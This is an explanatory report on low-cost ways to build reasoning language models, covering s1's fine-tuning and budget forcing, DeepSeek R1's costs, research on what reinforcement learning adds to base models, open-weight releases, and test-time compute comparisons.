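Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. It raised the model's score from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. The fine-tuned model did better than o1-preview, the early version of o1, on the AIME (o1-preview scored 44.6%) but far worse on GPQA Diamond (o1-preview scored 73.3%).

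The paper's other idea, budget forcing, controls how long a reasoning model thinks without changing its weights. The model produces a special marker when it has finished thinking. The software can insert this marker early to shorten the thinking, or block it and add the word "Wait" to make the model continue. In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

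Repeating this trick raised s1's AIME score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 correct answers on only 30 problems. The gains leveled off after about six repetitions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that any method that extends a single line of thought has no alternative attempts to fall back on, so a model that misunderstands the problem at the start has to correct itself along the same path.

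Replacing the teacher model made a bigger difference. For s1.1, the team kept the questions and had R1 write new reasoning for them. Without budget forcing, the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, a gain of seven problems. Adding "Wait" to s1.1 did not improve its score on either year's exam.

The team also tested whether its careful selection had been worth the trouble:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Fine-tuning time (H100 chip-hours) |
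|---|---|---|
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0% | 7 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | not reported |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety of subject | 26.7% | not reported |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 394 |

Selection clearly helped compared with choosing only for variety. The comparison with the full set is less certain, because the team's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. AIME scores are noisy in general. Published scores on the 2024 exam for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model range from 58.3%, in a table by Muennighoff and colleagues, to 83.3%, in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025).

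The same recipe did little for weaker models. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Qwen models fine-tuned on s1's 1,000 examples scored 6.7% on the AIME at 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, 10.0% at 7 billion and 36.7% at 32 billion. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 40.0% on the same test. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their base model could already reason and that fine-tuning only brought out this ability. If they are right, 1,000 examples are enough only for people who can get a strong base model.

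### Reinforcement learning on a small budget

Some groups copied the reinforcement learning as well. DeepScaleR, for instance, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers applied further reinforcement learning to the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. It is one of the few such models whose improvement was confirmed by outside testers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that most of the others had no meaningful advantage over the model they started from.

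DeepScaleR specializes in mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no computation. Its developers started with a model that Alibaba had pretrained and DeepSeek had already taught to reason. DeepScaleR then helped produce another copy, Light-R1, one of the two 32B models that matched DeepSeek's. Light-R1's developers used DeepScaleR to find the hard problems in a set of a million mathematics problems, and sent only those to R1.

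Reinforcement learning on a large model costs far more than fine-tuning on somebody else's solutions, because the model has to generate every attempt itself. MiniMax spent three weeks on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, using 512 chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost as $530,000.

### What s1's 26 minutes cost

A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how each weight should change. For s1, the 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens and the model went through them five times:

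6 × 32 billion parameters × 23.5 million tokens = 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Pretraining Qwen2.5 involved trillions of tokens. Assume 6.1 trillion, the number that *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives for Olmo 3.1, a model of the same size from the Allen Institute for AI:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 6.1 trillion tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

On this assumption, pretraining took about 260,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning. If Alibaba used three times as many tokens, the ratio would be nearly 800,000. The gap in chip-hours is similar. Fine-tuning s1 took 7 chip-hours, while training Olmo 3.1 took about 1.4 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek also assumes, fine-tuning s1 cost $14 and training Olmo 3.1 cost $2.75 million.

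By the same rule, DeepSeek's distillation into the 32B Qwen model took several hundred times as much compute as s1, since it made two or three passes over about 4.3 billion tokens. That is still only around 0.2% of the assumed pretraining compute.

The $14 covers a single successful run. It leaves out:

- **The base model.** Olmo 3.1's $2.75 million suggests the scale, and Alibaba paid it.
- **The teacher.** Google paid to develop Gemini. The s1 team then had it write about 210 million tokens of reasoning, 45 times as much as the final set contains.
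- **Other runs.** Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, or $788. The team made several smaller comparisons too.
- **Salaries.** The paper has ten authors. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. One working day at the bottom of that range costs about as much as 28 runs of s1.

Somebody repeating the experiment today would avoid most of these costs, because the Stanford group published its data, code and weights, and Qwen's weights were already free. So $14 is a reasonable estimate of the computing cost of making another s1, but a poor guide to what it cost to find the method. The computing cost matters more for the spread of an existing ability, while the cost of finding the method matters more for a small group hoping to discover the next technique before a large company does.

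### What R1 cost

In early 2025 many people repeated the figure of $5.6 million as the price of DeepSeek's success. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not R1. The later paper adds $294,000 for R1. Both papers multiply hours on H800 chips by a rental price of $2:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
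| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 figure is credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from V3's size and training data that training took 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 was also efficient to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, eleven times DeepSeek's reported figure, on better chips, for results that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes as comparable or worse.

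R1's own training cost about 5% as much as V3. That is cheap for an improvement of this size, but it is a much larger fraction than s1's, and only a company with a base model as good as V3 could do it.

The same four omissions apply here, although the table does cover the base model if one adds the two prices together. DeepSeek acted as its own teacher for most of R1's training, but V3's post-training drew on reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series. The $10,000 for that post-training therefore leaves out the cost of developing the earlier model. The base model was also trained on web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that it did not add these on purpose, but accepts that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

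The cost figures also leave out failed and preparatory work, which is a larger gap. The V3 report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments. For R1, DeepSeek first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using different chips that the total does not count. It also tried and abandoned a model that would judge each step of a solution and a search method borrowed from game-playing programs.

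The cost of such work adds up quickly. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes trying four settings for a single fine-tuning stage, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $74,000, a quarter of R1's entire published cost.

DeepSeek hasn't published its total research spending. If final training runs used 12% to 23% of its research compute, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the compute behind V3 and R1 cost between $26 million and $48 million, excluding salaries. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors. Paying them for two months, even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for junior staff, would cost about $300,000, slightly more than the published cost of R1.

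DeepSeek is therefore a poor example of a small actor. It was a well-funded company with at least 2,048 advanced chips, and its chief executive has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". R1 is better evidence that a company with much less compute than OpenAI could follow it quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵.

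### Why copying runs in both directions

Economists speak of a spillover when one firm's research benefits other firms. Epoch AI's clearest example involves AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design, because DeepMind's full description came out on the same day as the team's own paper. On a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute.

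A well-chosen hint can evidently save a follower years of exploration, but Epoch AI doubts that spillovers help followers more than leaders. Leading companies can read academic papers and examine open models like anyone else. After DeepSeek published its method, OpenAI and Google could try any part of it they didn't already have, and they had more chips to try it on. Researchers also move in both directions between leaders and followers, and many leave universities for the companies with the most compute, which can pay them well. Epoch AI puts junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000.

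Openness makes the exchange more lopsided, because OpenAI can read everything DeepSeek publishes, while DeepSeek gets only a product and a few hints. A follower that publishes everything greatly helps the groups behind it, as the copies of R1 show, but it cannot keep an advantage over the leading companies.

Epoch AI also doubts that spillovers are large enough to offset having ten times less compute. According to one study it cites, a firm's market value rises by only 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. Epoch AI admits that this comparison is loose, since market value is not the same as capability. The argument from timing is stronger. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leaders would use those months to improve their models.

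Reasoning may be an exception, because it improved models far more than most new techniques do. For a while, a company that had adopted it could build better models than a richer one that hadn't. That advantage ended once the richer companies adopted reasoning too. OpenAI was the first company to have it.

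## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised its base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model may have learned nearly all of the mathematics in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may have only taught it to use that knowledge reliably. Or reinforcement learning may have taught it to solve problems that were beyond the base model's ability. The difference matters to a team that can't pay for pretraining, because if cheap training only brings out what a base model already contains, the team can get no further than that model allows.

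Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI defends the first view, which researchers call elicitation, in his Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which most teams start with a new chassis and engine and spend the year improving everything around them. The best teams gain more within a season than from one chassis to the next. When the Allen Institute reworked the post-training of its OLMoE model, the average test score rose from 35 to 48, although most of the pretraining stayed the same. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems now achieves more than fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions did, which would be odd if the model were learning mathematics from nothing. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks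 it is often safer to assume that they came from pretraining.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Both views predict a better score on the first attempt. To tell them apart, researchers take problems that the base model usually gets wrong and check whether it ever gets them right. They use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

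1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 256 independent attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92).

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training makes it solve six of the problems every time and never solve the other four, both figures become 60%.

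Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost all their comparisons. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems to the AIME, as well as programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the harder mathematics sets, the 32B base model could solve about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128.

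Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern over the course of one training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the choice made little difference.

Base models might reach some correct answers by guessing. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such grade-school problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes every test.

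Distillation, by contrast, produced a 7B model that clearly beat its base model at every value of *k*. DeepSeek had trained it on R1's solutions, which can include ones that the base model would never have produced. The result fits DeepSeek's own finding that distilling R1 into a 32B Qwen model improved it far more than reinforcement learning did.

Still, pass@256 does not measure what most users get. Someone who can't tell which of 256 answers is right gains nothing from the one good answer among them, and is much better off with a model that succeeds every time instead of one time in 100. The problems lost in training matter more to people who can check answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most useful on problems a model solves only occasionally (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Training that drops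 those problems can raise a model's score while making it less useful to anyone who runs it many times.

### Rewards from a coin toss

If training mainly brings out existing ability, perhaps the rewards don't need to be very accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, before this training. They trained copies with the algorithm DeepSeek used, changing only what earned a reward.

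| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. But Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

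Even for Qwen, the effect mostly disappeared on new problems. On the 2024 AIME, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random rewards added 10.2. On the 2025 exam, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, even with useless rewards, the share with code rose to around 90% or more. This increase can't explain the whole gain, because if each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, moving from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 percentage points.

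In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues suggest how random rewards could strengthen a model's habits. The algorithm limits how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text, in proportion to its current probability. With a 20% limit, a phrase that the model writes 1% of the time can rise only to 1.2%, while one that it writes 90% of the time can rise all the way to 100%. Over many random updates, common habits gain at the expense of rare ones.

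*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark from May 2025, too recent for Qwen to have memorised, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

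They also found that Qwen's base models do much worse when a prompt uses the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the models could already get without that format.

In a third account, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes in a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

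### Random rewards on OLMo-2

Leaked test questions can't explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got large gains from random rewards on arithmetic word problems they had generated themselves. They used OLMo-2 7B because the Allen Institute has published copies of it saved at many points during its training.

Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems, but correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. The Allen Institute then put the model through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected, more task-focused data. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting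 score of 13.5%.

The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight produced most of the gain, and across twelve copies of the model saved during mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Random rewards are therefore too unreliable to be a practical training method. The gains are still interesting because a coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to come from the model and the questions. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run still improved from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

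In the same study, two saved copies of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning. After training with the same correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A free base model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to what someone could make out of it.

These experiments also give small teams reason to doubt that a low-cost training method will work on every model. Many papers on low-cost reinforcement learning tested their methods mainly or only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods, one that trains on a single example and one that needs no answer key. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the other models tested.

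### When training does extend ability

It is hard to show that a model has learned something new without knowing exactly what was in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the data themselves. They pretrained small models, with 100 million parameters, on word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

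On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on problems longer than any in pretraining. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard for the model did not have this effect.

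Zhang and colleagues also varied the stories in which the problems were set. Reinforcement learning could carry the model's skills over to a type of story that made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not to one that made up 0.1% or less. Their models were thousands of times smaller than a commercial one, so the exact percentages may not hold at that scale, but other papers support the general pattern. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught Qwen and Llama models to combine skills only if they already had the separate skills. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues conclude in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) that success depends on how likely the base model already is to do the right thing.

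In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved a mathematical version of this, which they call the base model barrier. In their simplified model, the number of attempts training needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the base model's chance of producing the correct answer. If α is 1%, about one attempt in 100 earns a reward, and training can build on it. But if the answer is 20 tokens long, with 10 options for each token, and the base model can only guess, then α is 10⁻²⁰ and training could need about 10²⁰ attempts.

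Feedback on each token removes the barrier. Similarly, a combination lock with 20 dials of 10 digits each takes at most 200 tries to open if it clicks whenever a single dial is right, but could take far more if it only opens when all 20 are right. The proof covers the worst case for a simple linear model and assumes that each question has exactly one correct response. Real problems usually have many valid solutions, so the barrier may be lower in practice.

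The strongest evidence against a fixed ceiling comes from longer training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for much longer than usual on many kinds of tasks, with safeguards to stop it drifting too far at once. The trained model beat its base model across a wide range of *k*, and solved some problems that the base model never solved at any number of attempts tested. But the gains depended strongly on how competent the base model already was at a task, and also on the length of training.

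Long training is also more expensive. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, says that training for longer eventually stops helping. It ran a follow-up method on 64 H100 chips, which would cost about $92,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour.

Training on a few solutions from a teacher may be a cheaper way to push a model past its base model's limits. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had each model attempt every problem 256 times to find those at or just beyond its limit. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. They did this three times, so each model saw only about 60 teacher solutions. Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised pass@256 by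 an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain is distillation, since the new ideas came from the teacher.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question whether a falling pass@256 shows that a model has learned nothing new. During training, the model usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, its chance per attempt is probably around 1 in 8, and it would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and cause it to fail on other problems. In their experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they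 trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of these problems were probably very hard for the base model rather than impossible.

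The two sides largely describe different situations. The elicitation view fits ordinary, fairly short training on subjects that pretraining covers thoroughly, such as school mathematics and common programming tasks. Reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability when the model already has the component skills and sometimes solves slightly harder problems, especially if its developer trains it on those problems for a long time or supplies a few solutions from a teacher. If the base model lacks those skills, it produces correct answers too rarely for the training to reward them.

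### Who releases strong weights

A small team can choose good training problems and use solutions from a teacher model, but it can't easily make up for a weak base model, so how far it can get depends on which model weights others publish.

For years the best open-weight models usually came from Meta. According to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), by February 2026 all the contenders for best open model over the previous 12 months had come from China, and Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Meta's Llama as the default model for research.

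Companies have several reasons to give away such expensive models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 2024 essay that outsiders would improve Meta's models and that public scrutiny would make them safer. Lambert notes that Chinese laboratories build on one another's published work, so a company that shares its models can benefit when others do the same. Governments that want AI of their own also create demand for open models, which are probably their only practical starting point.

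Companies can stop publishing their models despite these reasons. According to Epoch AI, by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, before it apparently decided to offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba was also leaning towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, had dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1. If a company stops publishing, a start-up that builds on its models can keep using the weights it has already downloaded, but those fall further behind the frontier every month.

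Moonshot AI still publishes the weights of its best model, most recently Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains that Moonshot did not repeat the pretraining of the previous model, K3, released 99 days earlier. Instead, it used far more compute on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The model's score on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks rose from about 44 to 55. Post-training can evidently still add a great deal to a very large model, although here the company that owned the base model did the work, and it was expensive.

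Developers also decide what to leave out of training. A Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks before the open release. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. A developer that publishes only a finished model has already made many of the easy gains from reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues found that models which had already been through reinforcement learning barely improved with more of it, whatever rewards were used.

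Fine-tuning services let outsiders adapt a closed model. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on its own computers. OpenAI has also offered reinforcement learning this way, with the customer supplying the questions and a way to grade the answers. The customer can start from a much stronger model than any open one, without owning any chips. But the developer chooses which models and methods to offer, can inspect and reject the data, and keeps the weights. The customer also loses its version if the developer withdraws the service.

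### Running a model with trillions of parameters

Even when a company publishes its best weights, most people can't run them at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers a free download of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so all of them need to be in fast memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that takes 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 1.4 terabytes but loses some accuracy.

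Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed weights alone would fill 18 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is more chips than the Stanford group used to train s1. H100s normally come in servers of eight, so a user would need three servers, which would cost about $35,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour.

Training the model takes far more memory. Ordinary fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter because the software stores several other numbers for every weight. This model would need about 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small correction, avoids most of the extra memory but still requires loading the whole model.

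Well-funded start-ups and some universities could afford this. Hobbyists can rent access cheaply from a hosting company, paying by the token, but then they depend on a provider, as they would with a closed model. To keep full control, they need a model that fits on their own hardware. A 32B model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes 16 gigabytes and runs on a single good gaming card, but it has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

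## Small models that spend more compute when answering

A small model that fits on a gaming graphics card can spend longer working on each question. Anyone who has the weights can set this up, often without any training, so test-time compute is one of the easiest enhancements to adopt. Researchers have reported that small models using it beat models 14, 135 and 405 times their size. Nearly all of these results are on math problems with answers that are easy to check, and the cost calculations behind them tend to be incomplete.

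### Four ways to use the extra compute

The simplest way to spend more compute is to let the model write out more reasoning before it answers. R1 learned to do this in training, and s1's developers forced it by adding the word "Wait". The other three rely on many attempts.

In a majority vote, the software asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks each word, and returns the most common final answer. In best-of-n, a verifier scores n finished solutions and the software returns the highest-scoring one. If five attempts at a problem end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, and the verifier scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the vote returns 12 and best-of-5 returns 15. Some versions of best-of-n add up the scores of all solutions that share an answer, which here gives 0.6 for 12 and 1.7 for 15.

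It is also possible to score solutions before they are finished. This takes a process reward model, which is a verifier that judges each step. A common version, beam search, might run as follows:

1. The model writes 16 different first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four different next steps for each of these, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
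4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then picks one as in best-of-n.

Beam search wastes less compute on solutions that start badly. But Hariri and colleagues point out that if the verifier discards the beginning of every correct solution, using more compute later in the search can't recover those solutions.

### Beating a model 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied when extra attempts are a better use of compute than a larger model. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on the MATH-500 problems. They fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers and trained a process reward model, because existing models did neither job well. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

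No method was best at every difficulty level. On the two easiest levels, beam search did worse as the number of attempts grew, apparently because it found solutions that scored well but were wrong. Some were only a step or two long, and others ended in repetitive filler. Beam search helped on the third and fourth levels. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

When revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the software had to choose among the successive versions. By matching the method to the difficulty of each problem, Snell and colleagues could outperform best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for instance 64 attempts instead of 256. This comparison doesn't count the compute they spent on measuring difficulty.

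They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered only once. For a fair comparison, the two had to use the same total compute over their lifetimes, including pretraining. Answering takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. If the larger model has *M* times as many parameters and both train on the same data, the small model can therefore use

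*M* + 3(*M* − 1) / *R*

times its ordinary compute on each answer. Here *R* is the number of tokens the model writes for all its users, divided by the number of tokens in its pretraining data. With *M* = 14, the three values of *R* in the experiment give very different allowances:

| Tokens written per pretraining token (*R*) | Compute the small model can use per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times the ordinary amount |
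| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems when use was light. The larger model was the better use of compute on hard problems, and often under heavy use.

Most of the small model's compute allowance comes from what its developer saved on pretraining. Counting compute this way suits a company deciding what to build. Someone who downloads the weights has not pretrained either model, so the second term of the formula drops out, leaving the small model with 14 times its ordinary compute. The heavy-use results are therefore the relevant ones for that person, provided that a larger model is also free to download and they have the hardware to run it.

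### A 1B model against a 405B model

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, guided by process reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model they were compared with answered each question once.

| Model | Attempts | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
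| Llama 1B | up to 256 | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 1B | 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3B | up to 256 | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 405B | 1 | 71.4% | 23.3% |

The 1B model outscored the 405B model on MATH-500 by four problems out of 500, but it needed 512 attempts and still scored lower on the AIME. The 3B model outscored the 405B model on both tests, though by only two problems on the AIME.

The choice of verifier mattered a lot. With two of the four families of process reward model, the 8B Llama model did worse with search than with a plain majority vote. These verifiers were trained on other models' solutions and were unreliable on Llama's.

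Test-time compute was also weaker than distillation on hard problems. A 7B Qwen model guided by a 72B verifier scored 36.7% on the AIME, while a model of about the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions scored 63.3% with one answer. Combining the two methods worked better still. With many attempts and a verifier, the distilled model scored 83.3%, slightly above R1's 79.8%, though R1 stayed ahead on MATH-500, 97.3% to 95.2%.

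### What those answers cost

The figure of 2 FLOP per parameter per token applies to reading as well as writing. If all answers are equally long, 256 attempts by a 1B model cost less than one answer from a 405B model:

(256 × 2 × 1 billion) / (2 × 405 billion) = 0.6.

But something has to pick the best attempt. If a 7B verifier reads every one, the total becomes

(256 × 2 × 8 billion) / (2 × 405 billion) = 5.1.

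The verifier accounts for seven-eighths of this. The 1B model needed 512 attempts to win on MATH-500, and with that many attempts the ratio is 1.3 without a verifier and 10 with one.

Liu and colleagues give compute figures for the 3B model, which replace the assumption of equal length. They report 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for its answers and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for those of the 405B model, so the small model appears to use 28% less compute. These figures are consistent with counting only the compute used to write the answers, and they imply that the 3B model wrote about 98 times as many tokens as the 405B model. If a 7B verifier read each of those tokens once, the small model's total would be 2.4 times that of the large one. With a 72B verifier, the largest that Liu and colleagues tested, it would be 18 times.

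They also calculate that the distilled 7B model needed only a fifth of R1's compute. Their total for R1 matches what a model would need if it used all 671 billion parameters for every token, but R1 uses only 37 billion. Correcting this reduces R1's compute from 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 2.2 × 10¹⁷, which means the 7B model used almost four times as much compute as R1, not counting any verifier. Llama 405B, which does use all its parameters for every token, needs unusually high compute by current standards for a model used as a comparison.

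At this level of performance, small models save memory but usually not compute. At two bytes per parameter, the 405B model needs 810 gigabytes of memory, or eleven H100 chips. The 1B model and a 7B verifier together need 16 gigabytes. Someone with one good graphics card can't run the large model but could run the small pair overnight.

### The strongest small models of 2026

The best result for a small open model in 2026 probably belongs to VibeThinker-3B, from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, compared it with much larger open models on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad:

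| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 76.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B with extra test-time compute | 3 billion | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 78.3 |
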